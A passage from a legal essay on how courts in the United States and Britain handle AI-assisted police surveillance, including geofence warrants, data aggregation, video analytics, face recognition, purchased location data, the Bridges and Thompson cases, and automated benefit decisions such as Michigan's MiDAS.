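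Solove raises another limit that better magistrates could not remove. A warrant authorises a search for evidence of anything the government has made a crime, which in some states includes abortion. He asks whether some data should be off limits even with a warrant, as conversations with a lawyer or a priest generally are. *Chatrie* does not give location data that protection.

### Whether the police change anyway

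People usually defend rulings that free nobody by arguing that they change what police, prosecutors and companies do next. The best evidence for this is *Warshak*, a 2010 case on stored email, in which the appeals court found a violation but admitted the evidence because investigators had acted in good faith. The ruling bound only four states, but it led Google, Microsoft and other large providers to demand warrants for the contents of email across the country. By 2013 the Justice Department had also made it policy to get warrants.

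Geofences offer weaker support. The government argued in *Chatrie* that the police had not needed a warrant and had obtained one only as a precaution. Police were willing to get geofence warrants before any court required them, but they began doing so two years before *Carpenter*, so that decision cannot have started the practice. The practice also continued after the trial judge in *Chatrie* found the warrant unlawful in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* cites a federal appeals court's observation that the government was still seeking geofence data from Google in 2024. The trial judge's decision bound no other court, and the judge had still allowed prosecutors to use the evidence.

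Three days after the Supreme Court's ruling, ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned them in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) that subpoenas and ordinary court orders would no longer be enough for location data. Within two weeks of the ruling, the UNC School of Government gave similar advice to its readers in North Carolina. These publications show what lawyers advised, but finding out whether officers followed the advice would require a count of actual requests before and after June 2026.

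Companies have mixed reasons to enforce the rule. ZwillGen notes that the Fourth Amendment restricts the police and does not make providers liable. It expects a company that complies with a Stored Communications Act order to remain immune from suit unless earlier decisions had settled the point. A company may still refuse because its customers expect it to, and a firm of Google's size can afford lawyers to read each request. In *Chatrie*, for example, Google made the officers shorten their list. A small app company that has never seen a subpoena may hand over the data.

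Police can search a plate reader database without approval from anyone outside the department, so any change in practice has to come from the department's own rules and training, or from judges who are willing to exclude the evidence afterwards.

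## When software analyses data the police already hold

When an officer looks up a car in a plate reader database, a judge can at least identify when the officer ran the query. Much of what AI adds to police work has no such moment. Software matches records, links them to people and predicts what those people will do, often using data the police obtained long before. Fourth Amendment law barely addresses this work because it mostly governs how the police get information.

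### A fact that no single record contains

In a hypothetical case, a nurse goes to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting every Tuesday evening in a hall at the back of an office building. A city camera films a woman in a green coat entering the building, but the footage does not show her name or which room she visits. A plate reader logs the nurse's car two streets away. The police have also bought location data collected by a weather app. The data lists phones by code number and places one in the hall from seven to eight.

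Software can join these records in seconds. The phone spends every night at the nurse's address, so it is almost certainly hers. It arrives at the meeting when the woman in the green coat does and leaves with a dozen other phones at the end. The police can infer that the nurse probably has a drinking problem, which they could not have learned from any one of the three sources alone.

Under the view most courts have taken, the police needed no warrant for the video or the plate records, and some agencies say they need none for data they buy. So a judge who examines how the police got each record may find nothing wrong. The Bulwark's *Can the Fourth Amendment Survive Digital Surveillance?*, written before *Chatrie*, notes that the Supreme Court has not limited how the state pools and analyses information it has lawfully collected. *Chatrie* set no such limit either.

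There is a sensible reason for this, because detectives have always drawn conclusions from scattered facts, and nobody wants to require a warrant for that. But a detective once needed some reason to spend a week investigating the nurse, whereas software can work out the same thing about everyone who uses the hall before the police suspect any of them.

### What the Supreme Court has said about inference

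The justices argued about inference in *Kyllo*, the thermal imager case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the agents had only measured heat outside the house and drawn conclusions about what was inside, which he did not think could be a search when the information was publicly available. Justice Scalia rejected this "novel proposition that inference insulates a search". He answered that it would excuse even a device that saw through walls, since someone has to interpret a radar image too. He also pointed to a case in which agents had inferred from a beeper's signal that a can of ether was inside a house, and the Court had still found a search.

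Chief Justice Roberts repeated that line in *Carpenter*. The government had argued that cell-site records were too imprecise on their own to place Carpenter at the robberies. Roberts replied that the police could combine the records with other information to work out his movements.

This only partly helps the nurse. In all of these cases the police had done something to get new information, such as aiming a device at a house or ordering a company to hand over records, and the inferences they could draw made that step more intrusive. The Court did not hold that drawing a conclusion from lawfully held records is itself a search.

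The aggregation reasoning in *Jones* and *Carpenter* comes closer, because it is based on the idea that many harmless sightings can together reveal something private. But both cases involved one kind of data collected over a long period. The police have only a few evenings of data about the nurse, and they learn so much because they have different kinds of records. The Supreme Court still hasn't answered Kerr's question about whether to count camera footage and phone records together.

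But examining something the police already hold can be a search, as it was with the arrested man's phone in *Riley*. The federal appeals court in New York applied a similar idea to a government database in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019). Intelligence agencies may collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and they pick up some Americans' messages too. The court held that searching the stored messages for information about an American is separate from collecting them and must itself be reasonable. A trial judge later ruled that the searches in that case had required a warrant, though she admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds. Both precedents help the nurse, but they involved private communications, which are easier to protect than footage of a street.

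Justice Kagan's argument in *Chatrie* about officials choosing their hours from "an all-encompassing database" applies at least as well to a police archive as to Google's. *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the writer of a brief in *Chatrie*, argues that the Court's reasoning should cover other systems, including plate readers, that collect sensitive information about innocent people.

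But city cameras, like plate readers, mostly record public places, and Kagan found that police conducted a search when they acquired data from a company. To extend her reasoning, a judge would have to decide that police also acquire data when they query their own archive. Judge Hill did something similar in Oklahoma when she held that Deputy Alaniz's plate lookup was a search. Other trial judges could follow her wherever no higher court has ruled otherwise.

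That would cover an officer who types in the nurse's name. It would be harder to apply to software that links everyone's records overnight, because nobody asks about her in particular. Justice Gorsuch defines a search as looking through something to find something, which might cover the overnight linking. But he would apply that definition only to a person's own papers and effects, which could include her app data but probably not the city's video.

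### Searching video by description

Many American police departments now run Real-Time Crime Centers, where staff monitor feeds from cameras, plate readers and gunshot sensors. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, examines the software behind them in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025). It labels the people, vehicles, clothes and bags in each frame and stores the labels, so an officer can ask for every man with an umbrella and then follow one of them backwards from camera to camera. Chicago has linked more than 32,000 cameras. When the actor Jussie Smollett reported that two masked men had attacked him there, investigators traced the men back through public and private cameras and identified them. (They came to believe that Smollett had staged the attack.)

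Officers can also use plate readers to look for a vehicle without knowing its plate. The Congressional Research Service notes that one supplier lets them search for phrases such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back".

The main obstacle to calling this kind of analysis a search is the public observation doctrine. *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* defines it as the rule that the Fourth Amendment does not apply when police watch from a place where they have a right to be. Ferguson argues that the doctrine does not decide the question for video analytics, because the older cases involved officers who followed a car with a beeper or looked into a garden from a plane, while video analytics turns everything in view into searchable data, whether or not an officer is watching. He argues that *Jones* and *Carpenter* require courts to treat the use of these systems in crime centers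 as a search, because the systems let police look back through weeks of people's movements.

The argument that the question is open is convincing, but one reason given for it is weak. That reason is that computer vision is itself a search, because the system compares each new image with a store of labelled pictures. A modern neural network normally applies patterns it learned in training and does not look through the training pictures again. A search in the computing sense also need not be a search under the Fourth Amendment. A better reason is that software reduces the work involved. An officer looking for a red hat in a thousand hours of tape used to have to watch it, so he needed a good reason to start.

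Whether *Jones* and *Carpenter* require the result Ferguson wants depends on how much a city's cameras cover. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the federal appeals court in Chicago imagined a future in which cameras follow people from their front doors to work and back, but it ruled for the government on the three cameras in the case. Another appeals court, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said its approval of a pole camera might not extend to one used with "facial recognition, automated tracking or artificial intelligence". These warnings are not binding, but a trial judge could cite them. In a city like Chicago, a judge could reasonably hold today that following one person across the camera network for several days is a search, but it would be much harder to hold that a single query for white vans outside a robbed shop is one.

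Some systems also alert police without a query. In Ferguson's example, a city trying to catch people dumping rubbish by a river sets its cameras to report any truck on the bank. The government might compare this to a drug-sniffing dog. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a dog sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only the presence of something illegal. The comparison fails for most alerts because they report conduct that is usually legal, such as driving a truck beside a river or standing in a park at two in the morning.

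### Putting a name to a face

No American court appears to have held that police use of face recognition is in itself a search. Luckett (2025), in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, treats the question as open and asks whether the Fourth Amendment includes a right to be identified only by people who already know us.

The nearest Supreme Court precedent, *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), is discouraging. A grand jury wanted recordings of a man's voice, and the Court said that nobody can reasonably expect his voice to be unknown to others, or "that his face will be a mystery to the world". But a stranger who sees the nurse's face does not learn her name, and in 1973 the police could rarely have put a name to her face without asking someone who knew her. A judge could distinguish *Dionisio* on that ground, though most judges would probably want a higher court to do it first.

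Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, prefers to compare a face scan to a fingerprint. Stanley cites a ruling that officers may not take people's fingerprints during a brief street stop, even when they reasonably suspect a crime, and thinks the same rule should apply to face scans. The comparison is good in that both produce a unique identifier. It is weaker on how officers collect them, because an officer has to hold someone's hand to take a print but can photograph a face from across the road.

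So far, defendants have mostly challenged what the police did with a match. Cleveland police investigating the murder of Blake Story got a match from Clearview AI, whose software compares faces with photographs gathered from the internet. They used it to get a warrant for an apartment linked to Qeyeon Tolbert. The trial judge threw out the evidence. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, he likened the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough for probable cause on its own. According to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, an Ohio appeals court considered whether the detective's sworn statement had been truthful and found no violation. The case was on appeal again in April 2026, when NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief.

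An advantage of the trial judge's approach is that other judges can use it now without deciding whether face recognition is a search. It makes officers find other evidence before they enter someone's home. But it does not protect people whom the software identifies and the police then leave alone.

Defendants also need to know that the police used the software. According to the ACLU, New Orleans police secretly used live face recognition for two years, in breach of a city law. It played a role in dozens of arrests, and the people arrested were not told. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) reports that the state's highest court ruled unanimously on 24 June that prosecutors must tell criminal defendants about any use of the technology and how it contributed to the case. The ruling is about disclosure, but it should bring more disputes before judges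 who can decide whether there was a search.

A judge deciding whether face recognition is a search may not need one answer for every use of it. Police can compare one image from a robbed shop with a set of police photographs to learn who was in the shop. If they run the software on every camera in a city, they learn where everyone went, which resembles the tracking in *Carpenter* and the Baltimore aerial surveillance case. The second use is much easier to call a search under existing precedent.

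### Buying the data

In the nurse's case, the police paid for the app data. Kagan did not say in *Chatrie* whether that matters, and her wording could support either answer. Near the beginning of the opinion, she wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", which would not cover a purchase. Later she wrote that they conduct a search "when they acquire that information", which would. She was probably not thinking about purchases in either sentence, so the choice of verb should not decide the issue.

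In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that payment should make no difference. If people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services, a broker's resale of the data does not change that. Their argument is stronger for an app that collects location secretly, such as a flashlight app, because the user is even less likely to know about the recording.

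The government's best precedent for buying phone location data is probably *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), in which a plain-clothes detective bought two magazines from an adult bookshop. The Supreme Court found neither a search nor a seizure, because the shop had offered the magazines to anyone who would pay. Brokers also offer location data for sale. But the magazines belonged to the shop, while the *Chatrie* majority thought that people reasonably regard their location history as their own. A judge could rely on that difference today to hold that buying the data is a search.

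Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also argues that the data it buys raises no Fourth Amendment concern because it is tied to advertising identifiers rather than phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument spurious because the identifiers can be traced to people. The nurse could be identified because her phone's location at night showed where she lived. Google's data in *Chatrie* also carried no names until the last step.

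Gorsuch's approach, which looks to the terms of service, might leave police freer to buy location data. If the nurse accepted terms that let the weather app sell her location, her claim to own it is weaker. Gorsuch also treats a search by a private company acting as the government's agent as a government search, but brokers mostly collect data for advertisers, so this rule would help her only if the police had commissioned the collection.

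Judges have a harder time restricting purchases of other kinds of data. Under *Miller*, bank records still have no Fourth Amendment protection, and a broker's file may mix location with spending. Justice Alito warned in *Chatrie* that companies already have reasons to combine a user's data across phone plans, maps, payments and shopping. A judge faced with a mixed file would have to decide whether the protection for one part extends to the rest.

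Few judges may get the chance to rule on agencies' data purchases, because agencies rarely reveal them. Laperruque and Ringrose therefore want Congress to act. A bill to restrict the purchases passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to The Flaw. A statute could stop an agency from buying data even if the agency never uses the data to prosecute anyone.

### Judging surveillance by the power it gives

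Many scholars who want to fill these gaps start from privacy, but Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, starts from political power. He argues that automated surveillance lets a few people do what used to need a large police force, without the officers who might refuse an order or report an abuse. He recalls that the soldiers who entered South Korea's parliament in December 2024, after the president declared martial law, did not fire on the unarmed people blocking their way.

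He also points out that if cameras record every case of speeding or jaywalking, software may find probable cause to arrest almost anyone, and officials can then choose whom to arrest. Privacy arguments tend to leave out this danger, which could harm the nurse even if she has no secrets.

Tokson wants courts to assume that police will use AI systems widely and aggressively, and to rule before that happens. Ferguson (2022), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, similarly proposed designing checks on the assumption that officials will abuse their surveillance powers. For camera networks, Tokson favours judicial oversight under a standard that could be lower than probable cause. Police might be allowed to search stored video after someone reports a crime, but only for places or people with an obvious connection to it. He would also consider limiting such searches to serious crimes and barring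 the software from generating its own crime reports.

Judges could use part of this now. The Supreme Court has long said that the Fourth Amendment exists to prevent "a too permeating police surveillance", and *Chatrie* quotes the phrase. A judge deciding whether a camera network conducts searches can therefore consider how far the network reaches and how easily officials could misuse it. A judge could also hold that an automated alert is not enough to justify a stop, much as the Cleveland judge did with a face match.

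Nearly every government database gives officials some power, and judges have no obvious way to measure how close a particular database brings a city to authoritarian rule. Judge Lewis, who insisted on ruling on the facts as they are, would be unlikely to try. The more specific rules also look like legislation. A court cannot easily list the crimes serious enough to justify a video search. It also cannot create the civilian oversight boards that Tokson recommends, though it could count their absence against a police department.

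### Rules for whole programmes

A warrant is a poor fit for a system that records everyone, because the police have no suspect when they switch it on. A judge who thinks a warrant is the only possible safeguard must either ban the system or leave it unregulated. Brazeal, in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (2020), looks for an alternative in the law on police stops. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police have needed probable cause to arrest someone but only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, to stop them briefly. Brazeal would likewise require a warrant for the most intrusive searches of data and reasonable suspicion for lesser ones.

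He also proposes that judges review some surveillance programmes as a whole. His model is *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004). A driver had killed a cyclist, and a week later police stopped every car at the same place to ask for information. The Supreme Court upheld these brief stops although the officers suspected none of the drivers.

Brazeal thinks courts need both parts. If every search required suspicion, a programme that looks for terrorists among people nobody suspects would be unlawful, however useful it was. If courts reviewed programmes but kept the warrant rule for everything else, detectives could lose access to records they use early in an investigation to establish probable cause.

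*City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) is a serious obstacle. The Court struck down drug checkpoints because their main purpose was ordinary crime control, and city camera networks usually have the same purpose. *Lidster* was different because the police were looking for witnesses to a known crime. It therefore gives more support to searching video after a robbery than to software that scans video all day for anything suspicious, a distinction close to the one Tokson draws.

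Trial judges have some freedom to try this with video and plate records in places where no higher court has ruled. They have almost none with phone location data, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* generally require a warrant for it. Programme review also works better when the judge has written standards to assess. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required warrants for housing inspections but let inspectors get them under standards for a whole area, without evidence about each home. Few such standards exist for police video. Ferguson found no federal, state or local law on the use of Real-Time Crime Centers. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) notes that the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress on AI never mention the Fourth Amendment.

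### Limits on use

The most direct answer to the nurse's problem would be a rule on what police may do with data after they get it. *Maryland v. King* (2013) provides some precedent. The Court let police take DNA from people arrested for serious crimes, partly because, as Alito noted in *Chatrie*, a state statute limited how officials could use the records. A judge could apply that reasoning to a database and treat the absence of such limits as a sign that a search was unreasonable.

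But *King* began with a swab inside a man's cheek, which was plainly a search. If the police never conducted a search, a court does not have to decide whether their later use of the data was reasonable. The nurse would first have to persuade a judge that linking her records was a search.

*From Data to Decisions*, an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes avoiding this problem by treating AI inferences as "effects", the Amendment's word for personal property. Existing property law gives little support for that. Chatrie controlled his location history, but the nurse does not control a conclusion in a police computer and may not know it exists. The proposal would probably need a new Supreme Court precedent, or a statute giving people rights over what the government infers about them.

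Use limits are easier to impose when the police have a warrant, because the magistrate can write them into it, but they must also remain effective over time. In *Ganias*, investigators copied an accountant's computer files under a warrant, kept the copies for more than two years and then searched them for evidence of a different crime. They got a second warrant for that search, but by then the files they wanted no longer existed on his own computers. This was one of the cases the full appeals court decided on good faith alone, so it never ruled on whether keeping the copies that long was lawful.

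A legislature could set a date for deleting data the police hold, list the purposes for which police may link it, and require them to log every query and notify the people they look up. A court can order disclosure only when it has a case, and people have no reason to bring one unless someone tells them what the software found about them.

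## Live facial recognition in the British courts

American courts have not yet decided whether analysing a face is itself a search. In Britain, the Court of Appeal dealt with a similar question in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the case. The police had never stopped him or spoken to him, but he believed their software had scanned his face twice.

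### How a deployment works

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people in a public place with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Software turns each photograph into a template, a string of numbers that describes the features of the face. Officers put cameras on a van or a pole. When someone walks into range, the software finds the face in the video, makes a template of it and scores its similarity to those on the watchlist. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures, and if the officer decides they show the same person, colleagues nearby may stop that person. If there is no match, the system deletes the template at once.

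A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also flags more innocent people. Each photograph added to the list also adds a chance of a false match. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) at a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched about one person in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 faces, but one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. The Met has since raised the threshold to 0.64.

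Those test results come from *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court's judgment on the Met's use of the technology. The two judgments also show how much the practice has grown.

| | South Wales trial | Metropolitan Police |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | About 50, May 2017 to April 2019 | 130, September 2024 to May 2025 |
| People scanned | Perhaps 500,000 | 1,707,194 |
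| Length of watchlist | 400 to 800 | 13,419 to 19,199 |
| False alerts | 208 of 290 alerts, mid-2017 to June 2018 | None of 453 alerts, September to December 2024; 12 false alerts, January to early October 2025 |

The software now makes far fewer mistakes, even though the watchlists are roughly 20 to 40 times as long. But the police still have no interest in most of the people it scans. The average London deployment scanned about 13,000 people and found roughly nine of the 15,500 on its watchlist.

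### What Bridges won

Bridges said he had been a few feet from a police van on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, and near another at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. The police could not check whether they had scanned him, because the system would have deleted the data, but they accepted his account "for pragmatic reasons". The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because of a similar lack of proof.

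He used judicial review, a procedure for challenging whether a public body has acted lawfully, and relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life, and British courts apply it under the Human Rights Act 1998. A public body may interfere with private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and proportionate, meaning roughly that its benefits justify its effect on people's rights.

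The High Court ruled for the police in 2019, but it also held that scanning a face interferes with private life. The court reasoned that an ordinary police photograph taken in the street would not interfere, but the software extracts data that can identify someone uniquely. Scanning was an interference even though the face was visible to everyone and the system kept the data only for a moment. American defendants have been unable to get a similar ruling on the analysis of data.

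The High Court also held that the police did not need a new statute to use live facial recognition. Officers have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which lets them collect and use information as long as they avoid "intrusive methods" such as entering private property. The judges did not think a face scan was intrusive in that physical sense, and by the time of the appeal Bridges accepted that the police had the power. Judge-made law had authorised a new kind of mass scanning before Parliament considered it, and the limits on its use had to come from other sources.

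The Court of Appeal found those limits inadequate in August 2020. More intrusive measures require more precise rules, and the court placed face scanning somewhere between taking photographs and keeping people's fingerprints or DNA. The technology was new and automated, used sensitive data, and scanned crowds of people whom the police had no reason to look for.

The force's rules were too vague about who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used. One document listed suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone. The rules on location described the events where the force had tried the cameras but did not limit where it could use them next. The judges concluded that individual officers had too much discretion on both points, so the deployments were not in accordance with the law.

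Bridges lost on proportionality, which the judges discussed although they no longer needed to. They thought the effect on him was negligible and carried no more weight because the cameras had also scanned other people. This reasoning works poorly for mass surveillance, because if tiny intrusions on different people never add up, scanning a whole city is hardly more difficult to justify than scanning one street. The judges accepted that a court might have to consider everyone affected if someone challenged a general policy, but Bridges had challenged two particular deployments.

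### Data protection and bias

Two other parts of the ruling depended on statutes. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the force to assess the risks to people's rights before using the system. The court found the force's assessment defective because it wrongly assumed that the deployments complied with Article 8. The judges rejected a separate complaint about the force's policy document on sensitive data, partly because both deployments took place before the Act took effect.

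The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate. South Wales Police had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not release details of the faces it had used to train the system. An officer had looked at the race and sex of people who triggered alerts and seen no bias. But he did not know who had walked past without triggering one, so he could not work out the error rate for any group.

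The force also pointed out that an officer checked every match, but the judges replied that people misidentify faces too. They found that the force had not done enough to establish whether the software was biased, though they did not conclude that it was. That finding may be the most useful part of the ruling for other AI systems, because a public body cannot use a supplier's trade secrets to excuse its own failure to check for bias.

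The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but it granted no other remedy and did not write new rules for the force. To use the system lawfully, the force needed clear limits on whom it could put on a watchlist and where it could place cameras, a proper impact assessment, and reasonable steps to check for bias. The force's rules described the automatic deletion of unmatched faces but did not require it, and the judges said they should.

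### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

The Met had used live facial recognition since 2016. In February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to keep young people away from violence. The software had wrongly matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly assaulting Thompson. The officers doubted the match but still made Thompson prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

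Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. The Met published a new policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement over the original claim. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* credits the lawsuit with the new policy, which removed broad watchlist categories such as "associates" of people already listed. The lawsuit deserves only part of the credit, because the Met had decided to review its policy in March, after the stop but before the claim. The force admitted nearly four years after *Bridges* that parts of its rules were unclear.

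The new policy allows cameras at crime hotspots, at certain events and infrastructure sites, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone eligible for a watchlist will be. To find hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local policing area. A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate. Officers should not arrest someone on the basis of an alert alone.

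Thompson and Carlo amended their claim to challenge this policy, arguing that it let officers choose almost any busy place in London. Their expert, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85 per cent of the city, and later that they covered 62 per cent of its roads. The Met answered that only 7.6 per cent of London was both inside a hotspot and physically suitable for cameras.

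The judges, Holgate and Farbey, thought the expert's percentages were irrelevant and dismissed the claim in April 2026. A rule can cover most of a city and still stop officers from acting on a whim. The Met's policy, which the judges called "a long way from *Bridges*", set out who could go on a watchlist, where the cameras could go and why.

That is a good answer to the complaint that officers had too much discretion, but it does not show that the rules restrict the cameras very much. The claimants chose not to argue proportionality, which concerns whether the police should scan so many people, although they were challenging the kind of general policy that the Court of Appeal had treated separately in 2020. They also made only a faint argument about racial discrimination. Page (2026) says in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant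 questions unanswered. In April, Thompson was seeking to appeal.

### How this compares with the American cases

The British courts were quicker than the American ones. The Court of Appeal ruled 32 months after the first deployment Bridges complained about, and about four years after the Met began using the technology. The modern American cases reached a Supreme Court ruling six to nine years after the events. An American appeals court is a fairer comparison, because the Court of Appeal sits below Britain's Supreme Court. But the panel in *Chatrie* still took five years.

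Much of the difference came from how Bridges's case reached court. South Wales Police announced its deployments, so he knew what to challenge. He did not have to wait for a prosecution, and both sides wanted guidance before other forces adopted the system. Nobody asked the judges to exclude evidence, so the force could not defeat the claim by showing it had acted in good faith. An American police force that kept its software secret would be much harder to challenge, and a British one might be too, because neither ruling covered covert use.

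Kerr would warn that a court ruling during a trial might establish the wrong rule. The judges here avoided that, largely because they asked for clear limits on the police instead of setting a technical standard for the software. The same test still worked in 2026 on a much larger system, and it resembles Brazeal's proposal for reviewing whole surveillance programmes.

The courts have decided less than this suggests. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a post on a legal blog, notes that more than five years passed between *Bridges* and the next ruling on AI in public decisions. In that ruling, the judges declined to consider what permanent facial recognition cameras might lead to, or what would happen if the police connected the technology to ordinary CCTV, because they thought this would be speculation. That was reasonable for the CCTV network but less convincing for permanent cameras, since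 the Met had already installed some in Croydon, in south London.

Those cameras have since become a model for others. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed them in a six-month pilot that led to 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people. The Met then planned cameras for the West End and Soho. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) lists reports that Oxford Street would get permanent cameras in December. In November, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), 100 officers were testing handheld devices that scan the face of someone in front of them. A policy written for a van that leaves after a few hours may not suit permanent cameras or handheld devices.

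The April judgment did not discourage the expansion. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, as saying that the court had found its use lawful and "supported by strong safeguards". Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports his argument in June that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". He may be right about what the police need, but the court expressly declined to judge the merits of the technology.

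### Waiting for Parliament

The High Court said in 2019 that the Home Secretary had recognised, in a biometrics strategy that predated *Bridges*, that ministers could, and perhaps should, do more to codify the rules. The data protection regulator called the appeal judgment a useful step towards a clear legal framework (ICO, 2020).

More than five years later, on 4 December 2025, the government began consulting on a legal framework. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* described the existing legal basis as "a patchwork of common law, data protection, and human rights legislation". The government wanted wider use of the technology as well as clearer rules. Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) reproduces a ministerial statement that the government wished to support the technology's "adoption with a clearer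 legal framework".

The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the Home Office had promised in *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks. In April, Big Brother Watch said the government would put a framework before Parliament but was committed to a fivefold increase in use. In June the group was still urging the Met to stop until Parliament had legislated.

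*Bridges* may have reduced the pressure for a statute. The Court of Appeal accepted that a police force's own published policy could count as "law" for Article 8, so forces could fix the problem by rewriting their policies. Kerr fears this effect when a court grants some protection early. But governments often postpone difficult legislation even without court rulings, and the UK government had been slow before *Bridges* too. The consultation began before Thompson and Carlo lost, so their defeat did not prompt it. By contrast, Congress restricted wiretapping only after *Olmstead* had left people unprotected.

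The responses show what a statute could add. William Webster, the official who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, wants a "meaningful regulatory regime" (*Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, 2026). When the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020, the camera commissioner had no power to enforce the code he oversaw. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Liberty wants Parliament to list the permitted purposes and require independent approval for the most intrusive uses. Liberty had supported Bridges, whose lawyers asked the courts to limit watchlists to serious criminals at large and require reasonable suspicion that the people on them would be nearby. Neither court thought the law required those limits, but Parliament could impose them.

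## Automated decisions about people

The man whose disability payments stopped because cameras kept recording his car beside a building site can challenge the decision without having to prove that anyone searched him. Several older bodies of law allow this, although judges developed them for decisions made by officials, not software.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What a court can order |
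|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | The government took something the law entitled the person to, such as a benefit, without fair notice, reasons or a real chance to reply | Proper notice, a hearing, restored payments, an end to the procedure |
| Review of administrative action | The agency broke a statute, skipped a required step or decided irrationally | Cancel the decision or rule and make the agency start again |
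| Discrimination | Under many employment statutes, markedly worse results for a protected group; under the Constitution, intent | Compensation and changes in practice |
| Wrongful arrest | The police lacked probable cause or misled the magistrate | Damages and sometimes changes in policy |

Due process binds only the government. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), how much process a person gets depends on what he stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a wrong decision, how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost. In that case the Supreme Court let officials stop disability payments before holding a hearing. The man might therefore wait months for his hearing, and he could not prepare for it unless someone told him that the evidence was a list of license plate sightings.

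### Benefit cuts and fraud findings

In 2011 Idaho began using a new formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell, some by 20 or 30 per cent. The state called the formula a trade secret until a federal court, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, made it disclose the details. The formula was a spreadsheet, and the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records meant for building it because they were incomplete or made no sense. In 2016 the judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating due process. The state settled with a class of about 4,000 people and agreed to develop a new method.

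Courts are well suited to a case like this. One faulty formula had affected everyone in the class, the state knew who they were, and an expert could open the spreadsheet and explain the fault to a judge.

Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm that set the hours of home care for disabled people, and some of them lost many hours a week. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's highest court upheld a temporary order against the system because the agency had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. The claimants did not have to prove that the algorithm was wrong. Claims about notice are the easiest to prove without seeing the software, but they gain claimants the least, because an agency can give proper notice and then adopt the same algorithm.

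Judges who review a decision on its written reasons may not examine the software behind it. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected that the visa officer had used Chinook, a program that assembles information about applicants. The judge answered that an officer had made the decision and that the issue was whether it was reasonable. This approach makes sense if the program only saves typing, but less sense if it influences which facts the officer notices, because the written reasons would not reveal that influence.

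Michigan's errors were much larger. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS compared unemployment claims with employers' records and accused people of fraud when the two did not match. It sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped using and treated silence as an admission. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that about 34,000 (85 per cent) were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The usual estimate is that the state falsely accused about 40,000 people.

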